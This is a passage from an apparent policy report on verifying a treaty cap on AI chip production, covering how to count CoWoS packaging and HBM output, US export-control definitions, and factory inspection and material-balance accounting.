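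The gap between the upper limit and the number that fit in a grid is similar for real chips. *Trends and Infrastructure for AI* (Vardaman, 2025) gives the interposer of Nvidia's A100 an area of about 1,600 square millimetres. Dividing the wafer's area by that figure gives an upper limit of 44 interposers, but only 32 fit in a grid if they are square. AMD's MI300 has an interposer of about 60 by 50 millimetres, for which the upper limit is 23 and 16 fit in a grid.

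Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer in a similar way. It lays out each accelerator's dies and HBM stacks, estimates the size of the interposer beneath them and calculates how many interposers fit on a wafer. Its cost estimates provide a rough check for the B200. Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000, and its *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates packaging at about $1,100 per chip, which implies about 15 packages per wafer. If the B200's interposer is close in size to the 3.5 reticle fields of TSMC's first CoWoS-L product, a wafer would hold 16 in a grid.

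Amazon's Trainium2 is smaller. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 1.2 million of them entered packaging in 2025 and used about 45,000 wafers, so each wafer held about 25 to 30. This estimate is the less reliable of the two, because the wafer count comes from subtracting the other three designers' wafers from a rounded total.

A quota based on area should use square millimetres, because companies use the term "reticle field" loosely. TSMC equates 3.3 reticle fields with about 2,700 square millimetres, although 3.3 full fields would cover 2,831. The upper limit for a wafer is 26 packages using TSMC's figure, compared with 24 using the full-field area.

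### Why wafer and package quotas diverge

Interposers have steadily become larger. TSMC's annual report for 2019 gave a maximum interposer size of 1,700 square millimetres, about two reticle fields. By April 2026, TSMC was producing packages of 5.5 reticle fields and planned a 14-field version for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks (TSMC 2026). It had earlier announced a 9.5-field version for 2027. Versions larger than 14 fields, with up to 24 HBM stacks, should follow in 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*.

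Suppose a treaty allows 500,000 packaging wafers a year and every package works. That is enough for 8 million accelerators with interposers of 3.3 reticle fields, 4.5 million at 5.5 fields, or 1.5 million at 14 fields. If the treaty instead allowed 8 million packages a year, manufacturers could move to the 14-field size and use about 2.7 million wafers, more than five times as many.

A quota on wafers limits the amount of computing silicon more tightly than a quota on packages. A packaging wafer holds about 16 Blackwell accelerators with two large compute dies each, or 32 dies in total. It would hold three of the 14-field packages, with about 30 dies. Under a package quota, the number of dies could grow fivefold because each package would hold more of them. Neither quota limits the speed of each die, so FLOP/s per packaging wafer could still rise. Moving to the larger packages would cut the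 number of HBM stacks per wafer from 128 to 60, although the later stacks will be faster.

The number of dies in a package is also a design choice that can change late. Nvidia was rumoured to be putting four GPU dies and 16 HBM stacks in each Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reported in April that the foundry was still planning for two dies. Under a quota on packages, the four-die design would have used half as much of the quota per die as the two-die design.

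### Panels, wafer-sized systems and stacked dies

A unit based on round wafers stops working if the industry moves to panels. Dataquest's *TSMC and advanced packaging surge fueled by NVIDIA* describes TSMC's transition to CoPoS, or Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate, which replaces the wafer with a rectangular panel. In May 2026 SemiMedia reported that ASE had unveiled a packaging line for 310-millimetre panels.

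A quota in wafers would not cover panels unless the drafters supplied a conversion, and the obvious one, by area, would understate a panel's output. A square panel with 310-millimetre sides has an area of 96,100 square millimetres, 36 percent more than a wafer. But rectangular interposers waste less of a square panel than of a round wafer, and six of the long 14-field interposers fit on the panel, twice as many as on a wafer. If the treaty counted a panel as 1.36 wafers, a manufacturer that switched to panels could package 47 percent more accelerators under the same quota.

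Interposer area solves this problem as long as the quota counts the area of the interposers themselves, not the whole wafer or panel that TSMC cuts them from. Each accelerator design has a fixed interposer size, so its manufacturer could register the size once, and inspectors would multiply it by the number of working packages. A million packages with interposers of 3,000 square millimetres each would use 3,000 square metres of the quota. The four largest designers used about 560,000 packaging wafers in 2025, which would come to roughly 25,000 square metres if interposers covered a little over 60 percent of each wafer.

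A quota on area also handles very large systems better than a quota on packages or wafers. In 2029, TSMC plans to introduce SoW-X, a "system on wafer" that measures 40 reticle fields, about half the area of a wafer. According to SemiWiki, a system this size would have 64 HBM stacks. A quota on packages would count it as one package, the same as an H100 with five stacks, and a quota on wafers would count it as one wafer. A quota on area would count it the same as 12 interposers of 3.3 reticle fields each. The drafters would have to specify that the wired area counts even if TSMC never cuts it out of the wafer.

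Measuring output by area misses dies stacked on top of each other. TSMC says its 2028 package will hold about ten large compute dies, while Tom's Hardware reports 20 stacked compute chiplets, presumably two layers in ten positions. The second layer may not double computing power, because the lower die can overheat and many designers use the second layer for cache memory instead. An area quota would still give designers a reason to stack compute dies, so the registered design should also state the number of compute dies in every layer.

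### What counts as an interposer

A rule that measured the area of the "silicon interposer" would miss Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin accelerators. Both use CoWoS-L, in which only the small bridges are silicon. If the rule instead measured any silicon under the dies, it would count only the bridges, which are a fraction of the full area. Counting bridges would not identify the accelerator, because TSMC can use the same bridge in several products. CoWoS-R needs no silicon in the interposer.

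Manufacturers could also switch between variants to avoid a quota on one of them. Saleem, in *Morgan Stanley*, cites the bank's analysts as saying AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity, which Nvidia could convert to CoWoS-L. A treaty could list all three variants, but it would need an amendment for each new one. Outsiders already disagree about which chips use which variant. Epoch AI groups Trainium2 with the CoWoS-S products, while Vardaman lists it under CoWoS-R.

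It would be safer for the quota to count the area of the smallest rectangle in each package that encloses all the dies and memory stacks connected by wiring narrower than a set limit. The limit should be somewhat above 2 micrometres, the finest wiring that CoWoS-R allows, so that the definition covers all three variants. This definition would also work for packages with no interposer, such as those made with Intel's EMIB process, which places bridges in the substrate. Intel already gives the size of EMIB packages in reticle fields.

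This definition would also include some phone processors. Vardaman shows an Apple processor in InFO, another TSMC process that connects chips with fine wiring. A minimum area of one reticle field, or 858 square millimetres, would exclude small packages like these. It would still include any accelerator with a full-size computing die, since an 800-square-millimetre die and a single 121-square-millimetre HBM stack total 921 square millimetres. An accelerator with a much smaller die could fall below the minimum, so the minimum would need review as designs changed.

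### CoWoS products other than accelerators

Recent examples include Broadcom's Jericho and Tomahawk networking chips and AMD's Venice server processor, according to Counterpoint Research's *TSMC strengthening foundry leadership amid strong AI and packaging demand*. Vardaman lists a programmable chip from AMD's former Xilinx business that has HBM on a silicon interposer. Some of these products serve AI without being accelerators. For example, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) mention in *AI Capacity Constraints* that one of the Jericho chips connects GPUs in AI clusters.

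Patel and colleagues already attributed the vast majority of CoWoS demand to AI in July 2023. In 2025, the four chip designers in Epoch AI's analysis used all but 13 percent of CoWoS capacity. That 13 percent is roughly an upper limit on the share used for products other than AI accelerators, since it also includes idle capacity and other companies' accelerators.

Morgan Stanley's estimates by customer, which Alderson reproduces in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, suggest a smaller share. Unnamed "others" account for 19,000 of 670,000 packaging wafers in 2025, or 3 percent, and 15,000 of a million in 2026. But the allocations of Broadcom and AMD probably include some switches, processors and programmable chips, so the true share of products other than accelerators could be higher. Together, the two sets of estimates suggest that these products used between 3 and 10 percent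 of CoWoS in 2025.

Vardaman also estimates that AI made up only 59 percent of revenue from assembling high-performance computing packages in 2024. The other 41 percent covers server and network-switch packages in general, including those that do not use CoWoS, so the estimate does not necessarily contradict the previous point.

Even a small exemption could hide many accelerators. Five percent of a million packaging wafers is 50,000 wafers, enough for 450,000 accelerators of 5.5 reticle fields each. Checking for HBM would not distinguish accelerators from exempt products, since AMD's programmable chip has it too. The treaty could exempt individual designs after inspection instead of whole product categories, but somebody would have to approve each new design.

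The other option is to exempt nothing and count switches and server processors against the same quota as accelerators. Manufacturers then couldn't evade the cap by classifying accelerators as exempt products. Few unrelated products would be burdened, since they make up 3 to 10 percent of output, but the burden would grow if AMD began making Venice processors in large numbers.

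## Defining a unit of high-bandwidth memory output

An HBM quota could be measured in stacks, gigabytes, bandwidth, DRAM wafers or money. The table gives the first three for six accelerators, mostly from Nvidia's and Google's specifications.

| Accelerator | HBM stacks | DRAM dies per stack | Memory | Bandwidth | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 | 8 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.67 TB/s |
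| H200 | 6 | 8 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 8 | 8 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s |
| B300 | 8 | 12 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s |
| Rubin | 8 | 12 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 2.75 TB/s |
| TPU v7 | 8 | 8 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 0.92 TB/s |

A quota measured in gigabytes has to specify whether it counts installed or advertised memory. The H200's six stacks hold 24 GB each, or 144 GB in total, but Nvidia advertises 141 GB. For the B200, Nvidia lists 180 or 186 GB depending on the server, while Epoch AI uses the 192 GB that the chip's eight stacks hold. The quota should count installed memory, because a manufacturer could otherwise ship accelerators with part of the memory switched off and enable it later.

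### One processor with two amounts of memory

The H100 and H200 have the same computing die and the same rated computing speed, but an H200 would use up 76 percent more of a quota set in gigabytes. With a quota of 141 million gigabytes, Nvidia could make a million H200s or about 1.76 million H100s, and the H100s would have 76 percent more computing power in total. An H200 would use up 43 percent more than an H100 of a quota set in bandwidth, and 20 percent more of a quota set in stacks.

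Counting memory by the gigabyte makes an H200 count for 76 percent more than an H100. Whether that is too much depends on the work. The H200's extra memory adds little to a training run that keeps the arithmetic units busy. When a chip answers a single user, memory speed limits how fast it can respond. If a language model occupies 70 GB, the chip has to read all 70 GB to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so an H100 can produce at most 48 tokens a second and an H200 at most 69. That gain of 43 percent is still less than the 76 percent difference in gigabytes.

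The H200 does better with many users. The 70 GB model leaves 10 GB free on an H100 and 71 GB free on an H200 for the working data of users' conversations, so an H200 could hold about seven times as many conversations at once. Operators often spread a model over several chips, which makes the gap smaller, but the extra memory still has some value. A gigabyte quota would therefore push manufacturers towards chips with less memory. That is the wrong direction for a cap meant mainly to slow training, because these chips are worse at serving large models but about as good at many kinds of training.

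### Taller and faster stacks

Stacks are the easiest of the five units to count because memory makers test and sell them individually. But they can also put more memory in each stack and make each one faster.

| Change of product | Stacks | Gigabytes | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to H200 | +20% | +76% | +43% |
| B200 to B300 | No change | +50% | No change |
| B300 to Rubin | No change | No change | +175% |

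Nvidia gave the B300 50% more memory than the B200 by using stacks of twelve dies instead of eight. The industry standard for HBM4, the generation used in Rubin, allows sixteen dies of up to 4 GB each, or 64 GB per stack. The H100's stacks hold 16 GB each. A quota of 8 million stacks would therefore allow 128 million GB of memory if the stacks were like the H100's, or 512 million GB if they were the largest HBM4 stacks.

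If a quota counted stacks, designers could use taller stacks to build more accelerators. Five 64 GB HBM4 stacks running at Rubin's speed would provide 320 GB and almost 14 TB/s, more than the B300 gets from eight stacks. If a company redesigned an accelerator like the B300 around five such stacks, it could build 60 percent more of them under the same quota. The quota would also give memory makers a reason to develop taller stacks sooner.

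Counting the dies in each stack would account for differences in stack height but not in die capacity, which has grown from 2 GB in the H100 to 3 GB in the H200 and may reach 4 GB in HBM4. Measuring output in gigabytes would account for both. Inspectors could still count stacks if each manufacturer registered the capacity of every stack design. Output would then be the number of stacks of each design multiplied by its registered capacity.

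Measuring output in bandwidth would reflect the improvement from the B300 to Rubin, which measuring it in gigabytes does not, but bandwidth depends on the processor as well as the memory. The H200 and B200 both use 24 GB HBM3E stacks, but each stack delivers 0.8 TB/s in the H200 and 1.0 TB/s in the B200. Nvidia first announced Rubin with 13 TB/s and later raised the figure to 22 TB/s without adding a stack. A memory factory could declare the fastest speed at which its stacks pass their tests, but not the bandwidth of the accelerators that would contain them.

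Inspectors can measure bandwidth on the finished accelerator. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US Commerce Department export rule, sets a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on the "total DRAM bandwidth" of chips that may qualify for case-by-case review for sale to China. The H200 is below this limit and the B200 is above it. The total includes every DRAM chip the processor can reach, inside or outside the package, unless the exporter has already counted that connection among the chip's links to other equipment, so all fast memory counts toward one figure or the other. The independent laboratory that checks a chip's computing speed under this rule also checks its bandwidth, and it may choose which chips to test from each batch.

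A treaty could use this definition to cap the total memory bandwidth of all accelerators produced. Because that quota would apply to accelerators, inspectors would have nothing to count at the memory makers.

Epoch AI has estimated the total memory bandwidth of the chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have shipped by multiplying each model's quarterly shipments by its bandwidth. It found that the total has grown by about 4.1 times a year. Many chips come in several versions with different memory, so Epoch AI also tested how much the choice of version matters. The 90 percent range was 4.0 to 4.5 times a year for the growth and 68 to 75 million TB/s for the total, equal to the memory bandwidth of 20 to 22 million H100s. The growth combines two trends that the designers of a quota might want to treat differently, since companies are shipping more accelerators and newer accelerators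 have faster memory. For example, a B200 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100.

The H100 and H200 were again the hardest chips to estimate, because Nvidia reports their sales together. Epoch AI assumed that the H200's share rose along an S-shaped curve and fitted the curve to six pieces of public evidence. These suggested a share of about 5 percent in the second quarter of 2024, 55 percent in the fourth and 85 percent in early 2025. At a 55 percent share, a million H100s and H200s combined would contain about 114 million gigabytes of memory. If only the number of chips were known, the total could be anywhere from 80 million to 141 million gigabytes. A quota in gigabytes or bandwidth would therefore require manufacturers to report every model separately.

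### Money

Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars because the best public totals are in dollars. Goldman Sachs put the 2025 market at $36 billion, close to the Micron figure that Epoch AI uses. Memory makers do not consistently report even their HBM revenue, so Epoch AI estimates the market in individual quarters by dividing one company's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. If a company earned $1 billion from HBM and had 15 percent of the market, the market would be worth about $6.7 billion.

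Converting between dollars and physical units requires further assumptions. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024. To value them, Epoch AI assumes that they were mostly older 16 GB stacks, because Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64 GB in four stacks, and that they cost $12 to $15 a gigabyte. That gives a total of $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The same number of 24 GB stacks at the same price per gigabyte would have been worth 50% more.

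A treaty could not use dollars in this way, because the price of memory changes too much. In February 2026, *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) reported that memory prices were "doubling again". Suppose a treaty allowed $30 billion of HBM a year when the price was $15 a gigabyte. That would buy 2 billion gigabytes, but only 1 billion if the price doubled. *Memory Mania* also describes a price fall of more than 60 percent in the mid-1990s, after manufacturers had built too many factories. A 60 percent fall from $15 would raise the same quota to 5 billion gigabytes. These swings were in ordinary DRAM, and HBM prices may move less because buyers negotiate them in advance, but the two compete for the same factories.

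Manufacturers could also choose the price they declare. The three HBM makers sell ordinary server memory to many of the same customers, so a supplier could underprice the HBM and charge more for the rest of the order. Samsung also makes and packages processors, so it could supply HBM to its own packaging lines at an internal price.

Drafters could fix a price for each generation of HBM, as statisticians do when they calculate economic growth at constant prices. But the result would be a weighted count of gigabytes, which market prices would no longer affect. The dollar estimates would still help drafters choose the first quota. Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up about half of the B200's $6,400 production cost, which implies roughly $17 a gigabyte. At that price, the $35 billion HBM market of 2025 was about 2 billion gigabytes, enough for 11 million B200s.

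### How DRAM wafers become HBM

HBM and ordinary DRAM begin in the same factories. Their memory cells are alike, and so are most of the machines that make them. The dies differ because an HBM die needs room for vertical copper connections and a much wider set of data lines, so the manufacturer uses different photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer.

At the end of an ordinary DRAM line, the manufacturer tests the wafer, cuts it up and puts the dies into small packages, often one at a time. For HBM, the manufacturer must also add the copper-filled holes, grind the wafer thinner and stack the dies. The wafer is attached to a carrier during grinding to keep it from breaking. A finished HBM3E stack can be at most about 720 micrometres tall, less than the thickness of a single wafer before grinding, so a twelve-die stack needs thinner dies than an eight-die stack.

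The base die at the bottom of the stack comes from a separate wafer. Memory makers produced it themselves up to HBM3E. For HBM4, SK Hynix buys it from TSMC, and Samsung makes it on a 4 nm logic process. A quota measured in wafers would have to state whether base-die wafers count, and which company they count toward.

A manufacturer can easily switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM before a wafer starts production by choosing a different set of masks. Once the pattern is on the wafer, switching is nearly impossible, because an ordinary die has no place for the vertical connections an HBM stack needs, and an HBM die is of little use anywhere else. Inspectors could tell the two apart by examining a die. How fast a manufacturer could switch therefore depends mostly on its equipment for making the holes for these connections, grinding and stacking, and on how long customers take to approve the new stacks.

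Memory makers could convert a large amount of ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025), which relays a forecast from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, puts world DRAM capacity for 2026 at 40 billion gigabytes. If HBM takes four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte, converting a tenth of that capacity would replace 4 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory with 1 billion gigabytes of HBM, enough for about 3.5 million B300s. A government would have to take the capacity away from phone and computer makers during a boom, but it might be idle during a slump. Patel and colleagues report that memory factories use about 95 percent of their capacity in the best years and as little as 50 percent in the worst. A quota on HBM would therefore have to limit or monitor the stacking equipment as well. Otherwise, a country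 that wanted to leave the agreement could use its spare DRAM capacity to make HBM.

The ratio of three or four to one has two main causes: an HBM die is about twice the size of an ordinary DDR5 die with the same capacity, as Micron has told investors, and some stacks fail when the dies are bonded. If each of twelve dies bonds successfully 97 percent of the time, 69 percent of the stacks work. Twice the area divided by 0.69 gives 2.9, close to the ratio of three that Chiam and colleagues report for current HBM. With sixteen dies, only 61 percent of stacks would work at the same bonding rate. HBM4 also has twice as many data lines, which need more space on the die, so a ratio approaching four is plausible. The forecast that TrendForce relays already uses four for HBM, and 1.7 for GDDR7, the fast memory on graphics cards.

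AI's share of DRAM output is therefore much larger when measured in wafers than in gigabytes. In the same forecast, cloud AI needs about 3 exabytes of fast memory in 2026, which is 7.5 percent of the 40 exabytes but nearly 20 percent of the wafers. If all 3 exabytes were HBM, they would take 30 percent of the wafers, so they must include a good deal of GDDR7. Most DRAM goes elsewhere on either measure, so a quota on all DRAM wafers would mostly limit memory for phones, personal computers and ordinary servers.

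A quota restricted to wafers with HBM dies would avoid that, but the amount of memory it allows would rise over time. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung's newest DRAM process, known as 1c, produces about 70 percent more bits per wafer than its 1a process at the same yield. A manufacturer that switched its HBM from 1a to 1c could produce 70 percent more gigabytes within the same quota, and better stacking would add to that. DRAM density has only doubled in the past decade, which is slow by the industry's standards, so the increases would come in steps every few years. A treaty could adjust the quota at each step, but this would require the manufacturer's yields. Counting the gigabytes in working stacks would make these adjustments unnecessary.

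### The legal definition of HBM

A treaty would need a test for which memory counts as HBM, whichever unit it used. US export law has had one since December 2024. The rule in the Federal Register (2024) covers memory whose "memory bandwidth density", the bandwidth of a stack or package divided by its area, is more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. According to the rule, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

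The Bureau chose bandwidth density over plain bandwidth to stop chip designers from avoiding the rule by using more, smaller stacks. If the limit had been 500 gigabytes per second per stack, a manufacturer could have replaced one stack of 670 gigabytes per second with two of half the speed and half the area, and neither would have counted. Both would have the same density as the original, so the actual rule would cover them.

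The rule doesn't list the areas of existing stacks, and The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* pointed out that this made the numbers hard to interpret. Epoch AI assumes a footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres, or 121 square millimetres. A stack of that size crosses the threshold at 242 gigabytes per second. The H100's stacks deliver 670, a density of 5.5 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and the B200's have a density of 8.3. If Rubin's stacks have the same footprint, their density is almost 23. All of these stacks would still exceed the threshold if each side of the assumed footprint were off by a few millimetres.

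Ordinary memory is well below the threshold of 2. A GDDR7 chip that delivers 128 gigabytes per second in a 12 by 14 millimetre package has a density of about 0.8. Even at 48 gigabits per second on each data line, the highest speed planned for GDDR7, it would reach only 1.1. The density test also works better than one based on how the memory is built. A rule about stacking would include some high-capacity server modules, because they contain ordinary DRAM dies stacked with vertical connections. The density test excludes these modules because their low bandwidth keeps them far below the threshold.

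The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a February correction that repeats the same threshold, gives the full definition. The definition covers any DRAM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer could not avoid the controls by inventing a new format. It excludes HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Other parts of the export rules cover those chips.

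Later rules dealt mainly with processors. In April, an amendment by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) changed a deadline for chip designers. In November, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted exports to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that this control does not cover HBM sold on its own. The control's threshold is measured in total processing performance and equals about 758 H100s.

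With two changes, the definition would suit a production cap as a test of which memory counts. The first is to always divide by the area of the stack itself. The rule now uses the package's area when a stack comes inside one, so a larger package lowers the density. An H100 stack would drop to the threshold in a package of 335 square millimetres, nearly three times the stack's own footprint. Such a package would be awkward to connect to a processor, but a treaty that used the stack's area would not have to rely on that difficulty.

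As a second change, the treaty should use the highest speed at which a stack works in a test, regardless of the speed on its label. Otherwise, a manufacturer could label the same stack as a 240 gigabyte-per-second product, just below the threshold, and let the customer run it faster.

The exclusion for memory packaged with a processor does no harm if inspectors count each stack at its last test, before it goes to the packaging line. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* points out that the United States could target HBM only because manufacturers make it separately and join it to the processor later. The US definition includes a stack on a base die that only controls the memory and its connections. If memory makers added enough computing circuits for the base die to do a large share of the arithmetic, the whole stack might count as a processor. A cap should count the DRAM in such a product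 however it is classified.

The definition cannot serve as the counting unit, because it only sorts memory into two groups. Stacks from an H100 and a Rubin both count as HBM, though the Rubin stack is four times as fast and holds more than twice as much. US law tracks quantities of HBM by counting stacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows some sales of slower stacks, up to a density of 3.3, to packaging plants in China and other restricted countries. If the plant belongs to a company from outside the United States and its listed partners, the exporter must compare the number of stacks sent with the number in the finished chips that come back. A difference of more than 1 percent is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping more. Packaging failures alone could cause a larger difference, since Epoch AI estimates that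 even the mature CoWoS-S process has a yield of 95 to 99 percent.

A count of units works there because each exporter ships known products to a known plant. A cap that lasted several years would have to cover new generations of stacks, so it would need to count gigabytes. Drafters would still have to avoid confusing gigabytes with gigabits. In a separate test for advanced DRAM, the Federal Register notice sets a threshold of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, but its description of the accompanying note gives memory density in gigabytes, which are eight times as large. A 24 GB stack with the footprint Epoch AI gives has a density of about 1.6 gigabits per square millimetre, far above the threshold. In gigabytes its density is 0.2, so it would not count as advanced.

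## Checking declared output at the factories

Public information is too imprecise to show whether a manufacturer has kept to a packaging quota. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, only figures from which outsiders can guess at it. Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of TSMC's results call for the last quarter of 2025, contains two such figures, neither of which can be converted into a number of wafers. TSMC said that advanced packaging made up a little over 10 percent of its 2025 revenue, and that it planned to spend 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 investment budget on packaging, testing, photomasks and other items together.

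TSMC has also said it expects CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80 percent a year between 2022 and 2027, according to TrendForce. Calculating capacity from that rate requires a starting figure, and analysts' estimates for the end of 2023 range from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month. Any later figure calculated from them would have the same 23 percent spread.

### Changed plans and measurement errors

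Forecasts of TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 range from 88,000 to 150,000 wafers. TechSpot published the highest in 2024, based on TSMC's plans with its equipment suppliers. TrendForce (2024) relayed a much lower figure from the Taiwanese press, and DIGITIMES forecast a similar one in June 2025. Six months later, TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (2025) reported a forecast that was again far higher.

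| Published | Source | Forecast for the end of 2026, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | TechSpot | 140,000–150,000 |
| December 2024 | TrendForce | 90,000 |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 88,000 |
| December 2025 | TrendForce | 120,000–130,000 |
| June 2026 | TrendForce | 120,000–140,000 |

Most of the rise since June 2025 looks like a change of plan. DIGITIMES expected slower growth in Nvidia's shipments and a sharp fall in exports to China. Morgan Stanley later raised its forecast from 100,000 wafers to at least 120,000–130,000 because TSMC had decided to add 20,000 wafers a month of 3 nm production and would have to package the dies, according to iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*. TSMC also raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion at the start of the year to $60–64 billion, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

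Estimates of existing capacity are a better guide to measurement error than forecasts, because later decisions cannot change what already exists. Epoch AI uses a range of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025, while TrendForce reported 75,000 to 80,000 that December. The lowest and highest figures differ by 15,000 wafers a month, or 180,000 a year. At about 15 B200-sized packages per wafer, that is enough for 2.7 million accelerators a year.

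Estimates for the packaging contractors are even less certain. The June 2026 estimates add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at contractors. A year earlier, DIGITIMES had expected "CoWoS-like" packaging to make up 28 percent of a world total of 1.3 million wafers in 2026, or about 31,000 a month. Contractors may have expanded faster than expected, but different definitions could also explain part of the difference. TSMC already sends some simpler products to contractors, so two companies could count the same wafer.

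Estimates like these might expose a factory that packaged tens of thousands of undeclared wafers a month, but they could not confirm that a manufacturer had kept within a few percent of its quota. They also measure capacity, which is a poor guide to output when lines stand idle. Inspectors would have to enter the plants, count what is there and read the production records.

### Sites and inspection steps

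Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that make the logic dies for new leading AI chips. The later stages of production also involve few companies, but their plants are harder to count.

| Stage | Companies | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies for leading AI chips | Mainly TSMC | Fewer than 20 |
| CoWoS and similar packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, SJ Semiconductor and others | 10 at TSMC, unknown number at contractors |
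| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Unknown |

The figure of 10 comes from TrendForce's August 2026 report and covers all of TSMC's advanced packaging plants, some of which may do little or no CoWoS. Counting even one site for each packaging contractor brings the packaging total well above 10. If each of the three HBM makers stacks memory at two to four sites, inspectors would also have 6 to 12 memory sites to visit. Packaging and memory together therefore probably have at least as many plants as logic. Inspecting them instead of logic plants would not clearly require fewer inspections, but less of their output is unrelated to AI.

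The list of plants would need frequent updates. TSMC's Zhunan plant in northern Taiwan received its occupancy permit in December 2024, its Taichung plant was due to open in the first half of 2025, and equipment was arriving at Chiayi and Tainan at the end of that year. A treaty should therefore require companies to declare a plant before they install equipment in it.

Others have already proposed inspections of this kind for neighbouring parts of the industry. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests on-site checks at logic factories to confirm that they make no more than a maximum number of chips, or only authorised designs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes scheduled or unannounced visits to data centres, where auditors would read serial numbers, review inventory records, take photographs stamped with the time and place,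 and compare the results with figures reported to the US government. Adapted to packaging and memory, the procedure would have five steps:

1. **Declare.** Companies list every plant that joins dies to HBM or gives HBM stacks their last test. They register each product's interposer area, number of dies, number of stacks and gigabytes, and report monthly output.
2. **Count the machines and the wafers entering the line.** The slowest group of machines limits a plant's output. If its bonding machines could handle 10,000 wafers a month and it declares 6,000, inspectors should seal or watch the spare ones.
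3. **Read the production records.** Factory software logs each wafer as it passes through each machine. Inspectors compare these logs with delivery notes, test results and shipping papers, and interview staff.
4. **Sample finished units.** Inspectors choose packages and stacks at random, X-ray them to check the number of dies and stacks, and send a few to a laboratory.
5. **Reconcile.** Materials that entered the plant must equal those that left it, plus losses and any increase in stock.

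The samples can be small. If 1 percent of packages differ from their declared design, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. Sampling protects only against false descriptions, though. Inspectors cannot sample packages that have already left the building, so they also need the fifth step.

### Balancing memory against packages

HBM is well suited to such an account because every accelerator design uses a fixed number of stacks. For a packaging plant over one quarter:

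HBM stacks received = (stacks per package × good packages) + stacks lost + increase in stock

In 2025 Jun He, the TSMC vice-president in charge of advanced packaging, gave a figure for the left-hand side. He said that TSMC used about 10 million "HBM chips" a quarter, according to a newspaper report reproduced by SemiWiki. He could have meant stacks or the DRAM dies inside them, and each stack contains at least eight dies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 packaging wafers in 2025, or 94,000 a quarter. At 15 packages per wafer and eight stacks per package, those 94,000 wafers would hold about 11 million stacks, containing some 90 million dies, so Jun He must have meant stacks. His figure is still rather low, because AMD, Google and Amazon also use HBM, but it is a round number from a speech.

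The account might look like this, with invented figures for everything except the total received:

| Entry | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Received from memory makers | 10,000,000 |
| In 1,200,000 good packages | 9,600,000 |
| In 25,000 failed packages | 200,000 |
| Damaged or rejected before packaging | 20,000 |
| Increase in stock, including unfinished packages | 80,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 |

The unexplained 1 percent would be enough for 12,500 accelerators with eight stacks each, or 50,000 in a year. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work if each had more than 50,000 AI chips, but they warn that a covert training run could link sites of around 5,000 chips each. The 1 percent gap would supply ten sites of that smaller size a year. TSMC has expanded since Jun He spoke, so 1 percent would now be more accelerators.

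Several ordinary features of production could create or hide a gap of this size. The simplest is scrap. TSMC's best packaging yields are now 98 to 99 percent, so a plant that achieved 99 percent but reported 98 could divert about 12,000 of its 1.2 million packages a quarter and record their memory as lost. Lower yields produce more scrap, which makes diversion easier to hide. Jun He said in 2025 that TSMC had to keep yields above 90 percent to avoid financial losses, and at 90 percent, a million of the 10 million stacks would end up in failed packages. Inspectors should accept a failed package as a loss only when they can see it. The plant would keep its rejects, inspectors would match the serial numbers and test a few to confirm that they don't work, and the plant would then crush them in the inspectors' presence.

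Repairs have the opposite effect. If a plant logs a package as failed, repairs it and logs it again as good, its eight stacks are counted twice on the right-hand side of the account. Twelve thousand such packages would overstate the plant's use by 96,000 stacks, enough to hide the loss of that many. Allowing each serial number to appear only once in the final account prevents this.

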